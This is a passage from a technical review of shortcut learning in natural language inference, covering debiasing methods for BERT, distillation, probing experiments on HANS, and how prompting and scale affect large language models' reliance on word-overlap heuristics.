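Down-weighting a pair also discards whatever else it could teach. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, therefore keep every pair but ask for less confidence on those the heuristic solves. Their method, confidence regularisation, first trains a "teacher" BERT on MNLI in the ordinary way. It then flattens the teacher's probabilities t according to the bias-only model's success b_y, and trains a second BERT to match the result:

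target_j = t_j^(1 − b_y) / Σ_k t_k^(1 − b_y)

loss = −Σ_j target_j log p_j

Suppose the correct label is entailment, and the teacher gives it 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each. If the bias-only model's probability for entailment, b_y, is also 0.9, the targets become 0.40 for entailment and 0.30 for each of the others, so the second BERT is trained to predict entailment with low confidence. If b_y is only 0.05, the target for entailment is 0.89, almost the same as the teacher's 0.9.

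The correct label affects the target only through b_y, so a contradicting example helps only if the teacher has already learned its label. If the teacher confidently predicts entailment for it, the second BERT learns the same mistake.

### Debiasing without naming the heuristic

All these methods require someone to know the heuristic in advance. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) avoids this by using a copy of BERT with very little training as the bias-only model, on the assumption that networks learn simple cues first. To test this assumption, the researchers appended a number standing for a label to 30% of MNLI's training hypotheses. The number matched the correct label in 60 to 90% of those cases. Early in training, BERT was almost always right on test pairs with a correct number and almost always wrong on pairs with a misleading one.

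For MNLI, they trained the copy for three passes over 2,000 pairs. They used several passes because a copy trained for only one gives its top label a probability of around 0.4, and nearly uniform probabilities would leave the product's loss almost unchanged. They chose the settings so that the copy labelled 60 to 70% of unseen training pairs correctly and gave most of its answers a probability above 0.9.

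Results were fairly consistent across ten copies. Accuracy was 79 to 85% on development pairs that a simple overlap classifier solves and 56 to 59% on the others. When the pairs were split by a hypothesis-only classifier instead, the ranges were 72 to 77% and 48 to 50%. These gaps would be expected if the copies relied on both overlap and hypothesis-only cues, but pairs that simple classifiers solve may also be easier in general. If so, a briefly trained model will reduce the weight of easy pairs as well as those that contain shortcuts.

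Limiting a model's capacity has a similar effect to limiting its training. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), Sanh and colleagues trained a weak learner on MNLI and examined the 1,000 training pairs on which it was most confidently wrong. They found the known links between negation and contradiction and between word overlap and entailment, although they had not specified either in advance. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (2021), Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues derive the bias-only model from the main model's shallow layers instead of using a separate network, and train both at once.

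### Scores on MNLI and HANS

The table gives 2019 and 2020 results for BERT-base. The first row of each group shows ordinary training. HANS scores are overall accuracy, and a model using only the overlap heuristics would score 50%.

| Experiment | Training objective | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.2 | 62.4 |
| | Reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 |
| | Product of experts | 83.0 | 67.9 |
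| | Learned-mixin | 84.3 | 64.0 |
| | Learned-mixin with penalty | 84.0 | 66.2 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.5 | 61.9 |
| | Product of experts | 84.2 | 66.3 |
| | Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 84.0 | 69.3 |
| | Debiased focal loss, γ tuned on HANS | 82.8 | 72.0 |
| Utama and colleagues, overlap features | Ordinary | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| | Confidence regularisation | 84.3 | 69.1 |
| Utama and colleagues, briefly trained copy | Ordinary | 84.5 | 61.5 |
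| | Product of experts | 80.7 | 68.5 |
| | Product of experts with annealing | 81.9 | 66.8 |

Debiasing usually raises HANS accuracy by 4 to 8 points and lowers MNLI accuracy by up to about 1.5. MNLI accuracy falls more when the bias-only model is a briefly trained copy of the main model, probably because the copy classifies more pairs correctly and so removes more of the training signal. A bias-only model built on overlap features gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 on only 12% of MNLI pairs, compared with 53% of Quora question pairs, where debiasing lowers accuracy more.

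*Mind the Trade-off* traces the loss of MNLI accuracy to the pairs that the heuristic solves. Putting the bias-only model back at test time restored a debiased BERT's MNLI accuracy to the ordinary level, but also brought back its poor HANS performance. Confidence regularisation avoids the loss because BERT still learns from every pair. Its 8-point gain on HANS comes only partly from its treatment of the heuristic, since training a second BERT on the teacher's unmodified probabilities already raised the score from 61.1% to 64.4%.

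Annealing can also recover some MNLI accuracy. It gradually flattens the bias-only model's probabilities during training, so that the down-weighted pairs regain some influence. If they regain all of it, the benefit of down-weighting disappears. In a paraphrase experiment, a model whose loss had returned to the ordinary loss by the end of training did no better than one trained normally. A network can therefore pick up a shortcut late in training, even if it has avoided it until then.

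Overall accuracy does not show whether a debiased model recognises invalid inferences or just answers "entailment" less often, as BERT did after researchers balanced overlap across the labels. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) allows a better comparison by giving separate scores for supporting and contradicting pairs. Its "bias experts" need no named heuristic and separate the two kinds of MNLI training pair more sharply than the weak learner of Sanh and colleagues does. The last column gives d, the measure of how well a model distinguishes the two kinds.

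| HANS heuristic | Supporting | Contradicting | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 99.5 → 88.4 | 52.4 → 83.7 | 52 → 72 |
| Subsequence | 99.2 → 96.6 | 10.0 → 26.4 | 9 → 23 |
| Constituent | 99.4 → 95.5 | 17.8 → 45.2 | 17 → 41 |

On average, d rises from 26 to 45, so this BERT became better at distinguishing valid from invalid inferences. The improvement holds for all three heuristics, but the debiased model still accepts nearly three quarters of the invalid subsequence inferences.

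### Tuning, chance and the length of training

HANS has no development set, so some researchers chose hyperparameters using its test scores. Clark and colleagues did this for the penalty in their learned-mixin method and call it an important caveat. Tuning this way can change results considerably. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried five values of γ to make their comparison with learned-mixin fair, the best value raised the HANS score by 2.7 points and lowered the MNLI score by 1.2.

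Confidence regularisation has no such setting, and the default focal loss also improved results on HANS without tuning. But the choice of features can also depend on the test, and several of the bias-only models' features directly encode the heuristics that HANS was built to expose. The briefly trained copy is the best answer to this objection because it used no information about HANS. With the product of experts it scored 68.5%, about the same as the 67.9% that Clark and colleagues obtained with overlap features.

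Scores on HANS also vary widely between training runs, which makes small differences between methods hard to interpret. In *Mind the Trade-off*, the product of experts averaged 69.2% over five runs with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, against 61.1% and 1.1 points for ordinary training. The standard error of the difference is

√((2.6² + 1.1²) / 5) ≈ 1.3 points

An 8-point gain is far too large to be chance. The ranking of the methods is less certain, since three groups reported scores of 66.3%, 67.9% and 69.2% for a single method, the product of experts.

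A more serious problem is that ordinary training can reach similar scores. Bhargava and colleagues raised BERT-base from 54% to 69% without any debiasing by changing the training program, and longer fine-tuning helped too. This makes the results of He and colleagues harder to interpret, because they trained their debiased BERT models for eight passes through the data and the ordinary one for four. Their F1 scores imply an overall HANS accuracy of about 52% for ordinary training, 69% for debiasing with overlap features and 67% for debiasing with a hypothesis-only model. A hypothesis-only model cannot detect overlap, so the extra training may account for much of the gain from debiasing with it. By contrast, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that debiasing against hypothesis cues did not improve HANS scores.

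Bhargava et al. also reported that adapters, a Siamese network that encodes the premise and hypothesis separately, and HEX all failed on HANS. HEX is the closest of the three to debiasing, since it projects a superficial model's features out of the main model's internal vectors. He et al. had warned against removing features from text like this because the same words carry both the cue and the meaning. The failure of HEX is therefore stronger evidence against erasing information than against changing the loss, because a model trained with a changed loss can still use word overlap as part of a better rule.

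### Effects on other cues

*Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues (2023) showing that debiasing against one cue can increase a model's reliance on others. The product of experts could have this effect because it removes the reward for the rule in the bias-only model, but any other rule that fits the remaining pairs still lowers the loss, whether or not it is valid inference.

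Some of the earlier experiments weakly support this concern. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues debiased BERT against hypothesis cues, its accuracy on MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong rose from 77.6% to 79.2%, but its HANS accuracy fell from 61.9% to 60.4%. The fall is smaller than the standard deviation between ordinary runs, so it may be noise. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, debiasing with overlap features raised accuracy on two other NLI datasets by more than a percentage point and lowered it on two others by about half a point.

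One reply to Ravichander and colleagues is to target several cues at once. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues multiplied the main model's probabilities by those of both a hypothesis-only model and an overlap model. This raised accuracy to 78.6% on the hard MNLI pairs and 68.0% on HANS, so protecting against one cue need not weaken protection against the other. Another reply is to use the briefly trained copy, which picks up whatever cues are easiest to learn. Combined with confidence regularisation, this improved accuracy on all four of the other datasets by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Neither reply is complete, because a network may rely on a cue that no bias-only model has captured and no test set measures.

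Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on twelve datasets. Both of their debiasing methods improved accuracy on the ten datasets outside MNLI, by 0.2 to 3.8 points. These gains are easy to overrate because the team chose the strength of debiasing separately for each dataset, using its own development data, which someone facing an unknown distribution could not do.

As Stacey and colleagues point out, companies that let customers fine-tune closed models do not let them change the training process, so customers cannot use any of these losses on those models.

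### Distillation and invariance weighting

The teacher in confidence regularisation is the same size as the model it trains. More often, researchers use distillation to train a small student on the outputs of a larger teacher, and the student may then inherit the teacher's shortcuts or learn new ones from the data. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, tried to prevent this by giving more weight to pairs on which the teacher seems reliable. Their invariance-weighted distillation works as follows:

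1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each training pair in several ways that should preserve its label, for example by lowering the word overlap, adding a negation or changing active to passive.
2. The teacher labels every version, and the average disagreement between its answers gives a distance D for the pair.
3. The pair gets the weight w = exp(−D / τ), where τ controls how sharply the weight falls. The weights are rescaled to average one in each batch.
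4. The student trains on all the versions, both to predict the correct label and to match the teacher's probabilities. The weight applies only to the second part.

The table compares this method with standard distillation and with distillation on the rewritten pairs without weights. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Student | Test set | Standard | Rewritten pairs, no weights | Rewritten pairs, weighted |
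|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-xsmall | MNLI | 82.0 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3-xsmall | HANS | 52.3 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-xsmall | SNLI | 78.3 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MNLI | 81.9 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | HANS | 51.7 | 52.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | SNLI | 78.3 | 77.0 | 80.6 |

For DeBERTa, the full method improves HANS accuracy by 9.1 points over standard distillation, but data augmentation with the rewritten pairs alone accounts for 8.6 of them. Some of these rewrites are designed to break the link between word overlap and entailment that HANS tests. The weighting adds the remaining 0.5 points, which is less than the standard deviation of either method. The evidence for weighting is stronger with Qwen, where it adds 2.2 points on HANS and 3.6 on SNLI, although Qwen's HANS accuracy stays close to 50%.

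The weights matter so little for DeBERTa because they are nearly equal. In a sample of 5,000 MNLI pairs they averaged 0.87 before rescaling, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the weighted sample carried as much information as 4,931 equally weighted pairs. DeBERTa's average HANS accuracy stayed between 52.9% and 54.0% as τ was raised from 0.1, where the weights differ sharply, to 30, where they are almost equal. Adding data had a much larger effect, raising HANS accuracy with the full method from 52.0% with 5,000 training pairs to 68.2% with 50,000.

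Kannangara and Dutta also prove that their weights reduce the share of the student's learning signal that comes from spurious features. For the proof, they assume that the teacher's spurious responses vary randomly around zero across the rewrites, which they say excludes systematic dataset bias. The overlap heuristic is a systematic bias, so the proof does not cover it. If a teacher wrongly answered "entailment" to every version of a pair, D would be zero and the method would give that pair the greatest possible weight.

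## Evidence from inside the models

A model that fails on HANS may lack the information it needs, or it may have the information and not use it. Min and colleagues call the first possibility the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis and the second the Missed Connection Hypothesis, and accept that each could be true of some constructions. They used BERT's answers to infer what information BERT had, while other researchers have looked for the information in the network's internal vectors.

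### A new boundary for the same vectors

BERT's classifier divides the 768-dimensional space of summary vectors into a region for each label. A vector in the wrong region gets the wrong label, even if entailed and non-entailed pairs lie well apart. Two groups of vectors are linearly separable if some flat boundary has one group on each side, so that weights w and a constant b exist with

w · v + b > 0 for every entailed pair and < 0 for every other pair

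where v is the summary vector.

Delbari and Pilehvar measured how closely HANS meets this condition. They fine-tuned encoders on MNLI, froze them, and fitted a new linear classifier to the HANS vectors using the HANS labels. As a control, they repeated the fitting with shuffled labels. The table shows their results for BERT-base. SICK is a set of about 10,000 pairs of simple descriptive sentences.

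| Test data | BERT's own classifier | New linear classifier | New classifier, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI mismatched | 84.4 | 82.4 | 48.0 |
| HANS | 65.0 | 95.6 | 56.2 |
| Number test | 42.6 | 97.4 | 51.5 |
| Negation test | 56.0 | 80.1 | 47.9 |
| Word overlap test | 59.0 | 80.9 | 48.0 |
| SICK | 56.4 | 87.4 | 60.0 |

BERT's own classifier labelled 65.0% of all HANS pairs correctly, and the new classifier labelled 95.6% correctly, an improvement of about 31 points. On the contradicting pairs alone, BERT's own classifier scored only 32.4%. DistilBERT scored only 9.6% on those pairs, yet its vectors were 91.1% separable.

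In plots of the vectors, most HANS pairs lie in or near the region for entailed MNLI pairs, but the entailed and non-entailed HANS pairs form distinct groups there. Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the encoder has learned enough to separate the two groups and that the classifier's boundary is in the wrong place. They argue that fine-tuning arranges the MNLI vectors but includes no penalty for misplacing other vectors.

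Separability on HANS also rose as they increased the share of MNLI used for training from 5% to 100%, which they take as evidence that separability reflects knowledge of the task.

The shuffled labels show how much a linear classifier can achieve by overfitting. If r is the number of weights per pair, a least-squares fit to random two-way labels gets roughly this share of the same pairs right:

Φ(√(r / (1 − r)))

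where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For HANS, r is 768 / 30,000 = 0.0256, which gives 56.4%, almost exactly the reported 56.2%. On new pairs the expected score would be 50%, so the control scores seem to come from the pairs used for fitting. If the 95.6% does too, it is slightly inflated, but memorising individual pairs cannot explain a score 39 points above the control.

### Entailment or templates?

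A linear classifier's success on HANS could come from recognising templates. All the pairs from one template have the same label, so the classifier can succeed without any information about whether one sentence follows from the other.

In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide up to 769 points in general position into any two groups. If the vectors from each template lay close together, some boundary would separate the two labels even if each template's label had been chosen at random. HANS has only thirty templates. McCoy and colleagues count 114 categories when they separate every version of a template and every key word, such as "believed" or "assumed", but that is still far below 769.

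Shuffling labels among individual pairs does not test this explanation, because it gives pairs from the same template different labels. Delbari and Pilehvar report neither separability scores by template nor a control that withholds whole templates. The new classifier's 4.4% error rate on HANS amounts to about 1,320 misclassified pairs, so it could be guessing on all 2,000 passives.

They report one contrasting case. When they trained BERT on Quora question pairs, its vectors for PAWS were only 61.4% separable, compared with 57.2% for shuffled labels, so high separability is not automatic. But a classifier that relied on recognising templates would also do well on HANS and badly on PAWS, because PAWS, unlike HANS, does not consist of thirty templates with fixed labels. Measuring how well the Quora-trained BERT separates HANS would help distinguish the explanations.

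The 97.4% on the number test raises a similar doubt. In the examples Delbari and Pilehvar print, only the neutral pair has "less than" in its premise, and a classifier could use such phrases without comparing quantities.

The negation and word overlap tests provide better evidence for a misplaced boundary. Naik and colleagues added the same words to every hypothesis, so those words do not reveal the label. A new boundary raises BERT's accuracy on these tests by 22 to 24 points, almost to its accuracy on unaltered MNLI. Evidently, the vectors keep most of their information about the label, but the added words move many vectors across the old boundary. However, that information may include MNLI's usual cues, because the added words do not remove them.

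For HANS, an experiment with withheld templates would show whether the new classifier detects entailment or mostly recognises templates. Researchers could fit it to vectors from 24 templates, test it on the other six, and repeat this with different templates withheld. The baseline is BERT's own classifier, which scores 65.0% without using any HANS labels. If the new classifier stayed near 95% on both supporting and contradicting pairs from unfamiliar templates, the vectors would have to contain a signal for entailment that is common across templates. If it scored no more than 65%, the original result would mostly reflect recognition of templates.

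There is some reason to expect a low score. When McCoy and colleagues retrained all of BERT with some templates withheld, it averaged only about 65% on those templates. A linear classifier on a frozen encoder has far fewer weights to adjust, so it might overfit the familiar templates less, but it also cannot improve the encoder's vectors.

The claim that the old boundary is merely misplaced needs one more test, because Delbari and Pilehvar fitted a separate boundary to each dataset. The direction that separates the HANS labels may be largely unrelated to the one that separates MNLI's. If the claim is right, a single new boundary should work for both datasets.

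This kind of repair has worked on image models. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes networks that had learned to recognise both objects and backgrounds but gave backgrounds too much weight in the last layer. Retraining that layer on a small dataset in which backgrounds didn't predict the object made the networks rely less on backgrounds.

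The increase in separability with training also has two possible explanations. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that training on MNLI makes both relevant and spurious features easier to decode. Fine-tuning on MNLI may therefore teach BERT more about inference, or it may just make the summary vector encode more accurately which words match and in what order. Either change would help a linear classifier on HANS.

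### The classifier's random starting weights

Delbari and Pilehvar also attribute the instability of HANS scores between training runs to the classifier's random starting weights. They compared two BERT models that scored 67.6% and 52.8% on HANS but had almost the same separability, at 95.5% and 95.0%.

Two runs are a small sample, and real differences between encoders may not show up in scores this close to the maximum. The 100 copies in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* also differed in the order of their training pairs, and fine-tuning changed the encoder in every copy. If the encoder were fixed, a linear classifier's loss would have no separate local minima, and long enough training would lead to much the same boundary from any starting weights. The starting weights therefore probably matter largely because they affect how the encoder changes. That would fit the clusters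 that Juneja and colleagues found when they compared whole networks.

### Grammar in pre-trained BERT

Tests of pre-trained BERT avoid the problem of fixed labels in HANS because they use other sentences. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) hid the verb in a sentence and checked whether BERT scored the correct singular or plural form higher than the incorrect one. For example, in "the game that the guard hates is bad", the verb must agree with "game", not the nearer noun "guard".

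BERT-base chose the correct verb form in 96 to 97% of natural sentences with one to four misleading nouns between subject and verb. It still scored 83% when random words of the same grammatical type replaced the content words, so it was not relying only on which nouns and verbs usually go together. In constructed sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, it scored 85%, the same as people.

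Recognising that "The managers near the scientist resigned" does not entail "The scientist resigned" requires much the same knowledge. After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT got only 6% of such pairs right in the original HANS experiment. This contrast supports the Missed Connection Hypothesis for that construction.

The evidence is weaker for other constructions. English verbs do not agree with their objects, so Goldberg's test does not directly test whether BERT represents who was affected by an action. In "The senators were helped by the managers", the verb agrees with "senators", although the managers did the helping. A model that identified the grammatical subject and treated it as the one who acts would accept the same invalid passive inferences as BERT.

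Tenney and colleagues (2019), cited by Lovering and colleagues below, recovered semantic roles, such as who performs an action and who undergoes it, from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy. But they used vectors for words in a single sentence. To label a HANS pair, BERT must compare the roles in two sentences and pass the result to the summary vector.

*Open Sesame* (2019) gives a less favourable picture of BERT's handling of grammar. BERT's attention responded to sentence structure, but its scores for picking out the right noun were closer to those of uniform attention than to a perfect score.

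### How easily a network can extract a feature

A network may encode a useful feature and still rely on an easier one. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tests whether which feature a network relies on can be predicted from how easily it can extract each one after pre-training and how often the training data show that the easier one is unreliable.

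They measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's values to someone who already has the inputs. The calculation divides the data into blocks and trains a classifier on the earlier blocks before predicting each new one:

MDL = −Σ log₂ p(values in block i | classifier trained on blocks before i)

If a classifier learns a feature from a few examples, its later predictions are confident and correct, so the feature's minimum description length (MDL) is small. Two features may therefore have very different MDLs even if a classifier can eventually decode both with equal accuracy.

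Lovering and colleagues first used number sequences like those of Jha and colleagues and found a similar result. The network needed few counterexamples to learn an easy rule but often failed to learn a hard one. Detecting the misleading cue took about 400 bits. The easy rule took about 300, and the hardest rule, that the first and last numbers match, took about 398,000.

They then fine-tuned five language models to judge whether sentences are grammatical, using twenty combinations of a correct rule and a misleading cue. For each combination, they found the smallest share of counterexamples that let a model achieve nearly perfect performance. For BERT, this share had a rank correlation of −0.82 with the ratio

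MDL(misleading cue) / MDL(correct feature)

The easier the correct feature was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples BERT needed. If the correct feature was easier to extract than the cue, models could learn it without any counterexamples.

In MNLI, the 261 exceptions to the lexical overlap heuristic make up 0.07% of the training pairs, less than the lowest non-zero share that Lovering and colleagues tested (0.1%). By their account, BERT should learn the correct rule from so few exceptions only if sentence structure is about as easy to extract as word overlap. The comparison is rough, because their language experiments used only about 2,000 training sentences and involved no inference between sentences. They also say they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use one feature rather than another.

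This account could explain why 405 inverted pairs were enough to teach BERT about swapped subjects and objects but did much less for passives. BERT may represent the roles in a passive sentence in a form that is harder to extract. Measuring the MDL of these roles separately for active and passive sentences would test this.

Pre-training may also change which features a network relies on. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) used training data that fitted a grammatical rule and a surface rule equally well, and found that RoBERTa tended to use grammatical rules only after abundant pre-training. This fits RoBERTa's advantage over BERT on HANS.

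### How fine-tuning can distort features

Fine-tuning may also damage a useful representation. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pre-trained network and trains only the last layer. Fine-tuning averaged higher accuracy on images like the training data (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower accuracy on ten out-of-distribution sets (59.3% against 66.2%).

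For example, suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and a pre-trained network computes the feature x₁ + x₂ and multiplies it by a final weight of 1. In the training data, x₂ is always zero.

- Linear probing raises the final weight to 2, which gives the correct output for every input.
- Fine-tuning also changes the feature, but only its x₁ part, because x₂ never contributes to the training error. With very small steps, the final weight and the feature's weight on x₁ both rise to √2. Their product is 2, so the training outputs are correct, but the output for x₂ is √2 × 1 ≈ 1.41 instead of 2.

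The final weight now suits the changed part of the feature but not the unchanged part. Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version of this for two-layer linear networks. They propose training the last layer first and then fine-tuning everything, so that the features need to change less. This raised average out-of-distribution accuracy to 68.9%.

This mechanism would explain how the classifier's boundary could fail on HANS vectors that are still separable. However, Kumar and colleagues tested only images, and the evidence from NLI is mixed. Bhargava and colleagues' adapters, which leave the pre-trained weights unchanged, did worse on HANS than ordinary fine-tuning. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning BERT for more than ten passes through the data significantly improves its HANS scores, but if distortion grew with training, those scores should fall.

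Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence for distortion on HANS in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. They turned each pair into a sentence with a gap and had RoBERTa-large fill it with "yes", "maybe" or "no", so the model needed no new classifier. The table shows median accuracy before and after training on 512 MNLI pairs per label.

| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS |
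|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 51.1 | 62.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights | 82.7 | 60.2 |

Accuracy on contradicting lexical overlap pairs fell below 10%, while accuracy on supporting ones reached 100%. The model had no randomly initialised classifier, so that cannot be the cause. The penalty recovered most of the lost accuracy on HANS, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the network away from something useful.

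Fine-tuning does not always leave a model dependent on the overlap heuristic. Bhargava and colleagues reached 80% on HANS with ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large on all of MNLI. With a small training set, a network may learn the heuristic before it has seen enough exceptions to learn anything better.

### What it means to generalise

If the information is present but the prediction is wrong, whether the model "generalises" depends on what counts as the model. The complete system that Delbari and Pilehvar tested does not generalise to contradicting HANS pairs, since it mislabels two thirds of them. Its encoder might still generalise, in the sense that a different classifier could use its vectors to label the pairs correctly. As Delbari and Pilehvar acknowledge, finding that classifier requires data from the new distribution, so this does not help someone who has only the MNLI-trained system.

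Showing that a vector contains the information is also too weak a standard, because the two sentences already contain everything a competent reader needs. An encoder can only make the answer easier to extract. Lovering and colleagues suggest counting a feature as sufficiently encoded only when it is as accessible to the model as surface features such as word identity.

Anyone claiming that an encoder generalises to HANS should report how many labelled pairs a new classifier needs and how well it handles constructions missing from those pairs. If a few examples of swapped subjects and objects were enough for the classifier to get passives right, the encoder would have learned something general about who did what to whom, but if the classifier needed examples of every template, the encoder would have learned to tell the templates apart.

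## Large language models: what scale, prompting and fine-tuning change

Most encoders need training on labelled pairs before they can label new ones, so their HANS scores reflect both pre-training and MNLI training. Because LLMs can answer from an instruction alone, researchers can test them on HANS first, then measure what changes when they add examples to the prompt or fine-tune the model.

### The Megatron-Turing model

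The Megatron-Turing model of 2022, with 530 billion parameters, was an early sign that a network could partly avoid the overlap heuristics without fine-tuning. Its developers put solved HANS pairs in the prompt and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. With two solved pairs the model scored 70.2%, while GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, never did significantly better than random guessing. The solved pairs partly taught the answer format, since the average combined probability of the two answer words rose from 70% with no solved pairs to 100% with two.

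The developers took the solved pairs in the prompt from HANS's own training set but normally left out those with the construction being tested. When these were left out, only the largest and longest-trained version gained from more than a few solved pairs. When they were allowed, accuracy rose as the developers added more pairs. Examples in a prompt therefore help most with the constructions they show, much as HANS-like pairs in BERT's training data do.

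The model was also strongly biased towards one of the two answers, so the developers shifted its scores to correct for this. The table shows their results averaged over constructions, with 32 solved pairs in the prompt. As before, d measures how well a model distinguishes supporting from contradicting pairs.

| HANS heuristic | Supporting (s) | Contradicting (c) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 64 | 98 | 61 |
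| Subsequence | 84 | 61 | 45 |
| Constituent | 76 | 70 | 46 |

The model averaged 75% overall on supporting pairs and 76% on contradicting ones, almost the same as the crowdworkers' 75% and 77%. The correction helps balance the two figures, but it could not by itself produce an average d of 51, compared with 9 for the original BERT. The model also got 95% of the contradicting passives right, while all 100 copies of BERT failed on that construction.

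Its errors only partly resemble human ones. It was right on 26% of pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" → "The managers heard the secretary", whose premise can mislead people too. But it rejected more than half of the valid inferences like "The artist admired the professors and the manager" → "The artist admired the manager", which people find easy.

### Examples and reasoning in the prompt

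In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight LLMs on their Shortcut Suite. It has 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs, 3,000 HANS pairs for each heuristic, and MNLI pairs with added phrases or a changed style. They prompted the models with an instruction alone, an instruction with three random MNLI pairs, and an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives averages over the three HANS heuristics, in the order s / c / d.

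| Model | Instruction only | With three MNLI pairs | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96 / 85 / 81 | 94 / 88 / 82 | 96 / 85 / 81 |
| Gemini-Pro | 83 / 65 / 47 | 95 / 53 / 48 | 70 / 70 / 40 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65 / 61 / 26 | 94 / 24 / 18 | 73 / 57 / 30 |
| Mistral-7B | 54 / 82 / 36 | 77 / 63 / 40 | 77 / 72 / 49 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 98 / 16 / 15 | 92 / 24 / 17 | 55 / 58 / 13 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 69 / 43 / 12 | 100 / 3 / 3 | 72 / 47 / 19 |

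Giving GPT-3.5 three MNLI pairs reduced its accuracy on contradicting lexical overlap pairs from 83.8% to 38.7%. Most of this drop came from the model answering "entailment" more often, since its accuracy on supporting pairs rose by nearly 30 points on average and d fell only from 26 to 18.

When the examples came from the HANS pairs instead, GPT-3.5 averaged 83% on supporting pairs and 61% on contradicting ones, a d of 44. Compared with using no examples, accuracy rose by 18 points on supporting pairs and was unchanged on average on contradicting pairs. Yuan and colleagues describe the results as still worse than using no examples, but that is true only of some contradicting pairs.

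They also conclude that reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Reasoning raised LLaMA2-Chat-13B's accuracy on contradicting pairs from 16% to 58% but lowered its accuracy on supporting pairs from 98% to 55%, so the model just predicted "entailment" less often. Mistral-7B did improve, with d rising from 36 to 49, while GPT-4 hardly changed.

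A model's written reasoning can also support the wrong answer that the heuristic gives. For the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro described the two sentences as syntactically identical and answered "entailment".

A separate score for the consistency of such explanations is hard to trust. It uses an NLI model to check whether any two steps contradict each other. GPT-4 labelled every contradicting lexical overlap pair correctly when it reasoned, yet only 11% of its explanations passed this check, probably because one step restates the premise and another restates the hypothesis that conflicts with it.

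Whether larger models appear to rely more on shortcuts also depends on the measure. With an instruction alone, d showed no clear decline as model size increased. It was 7, 15 and 12 for the LLaMA2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. But when the prompt contained MNLI pairs, the largest model was the worst of the three.

GPT-4 did well on HANS but not on every kind of test. In another test, adding phrases such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis lowered its accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%, a drop about as large as that of the pre-trained encoders on the negation stress test. Accuracy rose to 67.3% when the prompt included worked explanations. A few labels may be wrong, because one of the six added phrases, "and history never change", is not a tautology and so could change the correct label.

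Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, compared a prompt containing eight SNLI pairs with two prompts that added explanations by GPT-4o, either of each example's correct label or of every possible label. With either kind of explanation, the model being tested had to write one of the same kind before answering. They measured overall accuracy on HANS, averaged over four sets of examples.

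| Model | Labels only | Correct label explained | Every label explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 86.4 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9 | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.0 | 84.1 | 84.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 74.7 | 78.5 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1 | 78.3 | 85.4 |

Considering a case for each label helped the weaker models most and made little difference to the stronger ones. It can also reduce accuracy on ordinary data, as when Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 89.8% to 82.7% on SNLI. DeepSeek-R1-8B was trained to reason before answering and scored 74.7% on HANS, so such training does not guarantee success there. But it is a small model trained on a larger model's outputs, so its score is weak evidence about the large reasoning models of late 2026.

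### Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning

HANS depends largely on who did what to whom, so stating this explicitly might help models. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* tests this with Abstract Meaning Representation, which turns a sentence into a graph. The graph of "The judge advised the scientist" has "advise" at the top, with labelled links to the judge as adviser and the scientist as the person advised. Swapping the two nouns keeps the same nodes but switches their roles.

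| Model | Input | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | Sentences | 91 | 82 |
| | Sentences and graphs | 75 | 87 |
| | Graphs | 68 | 70 |
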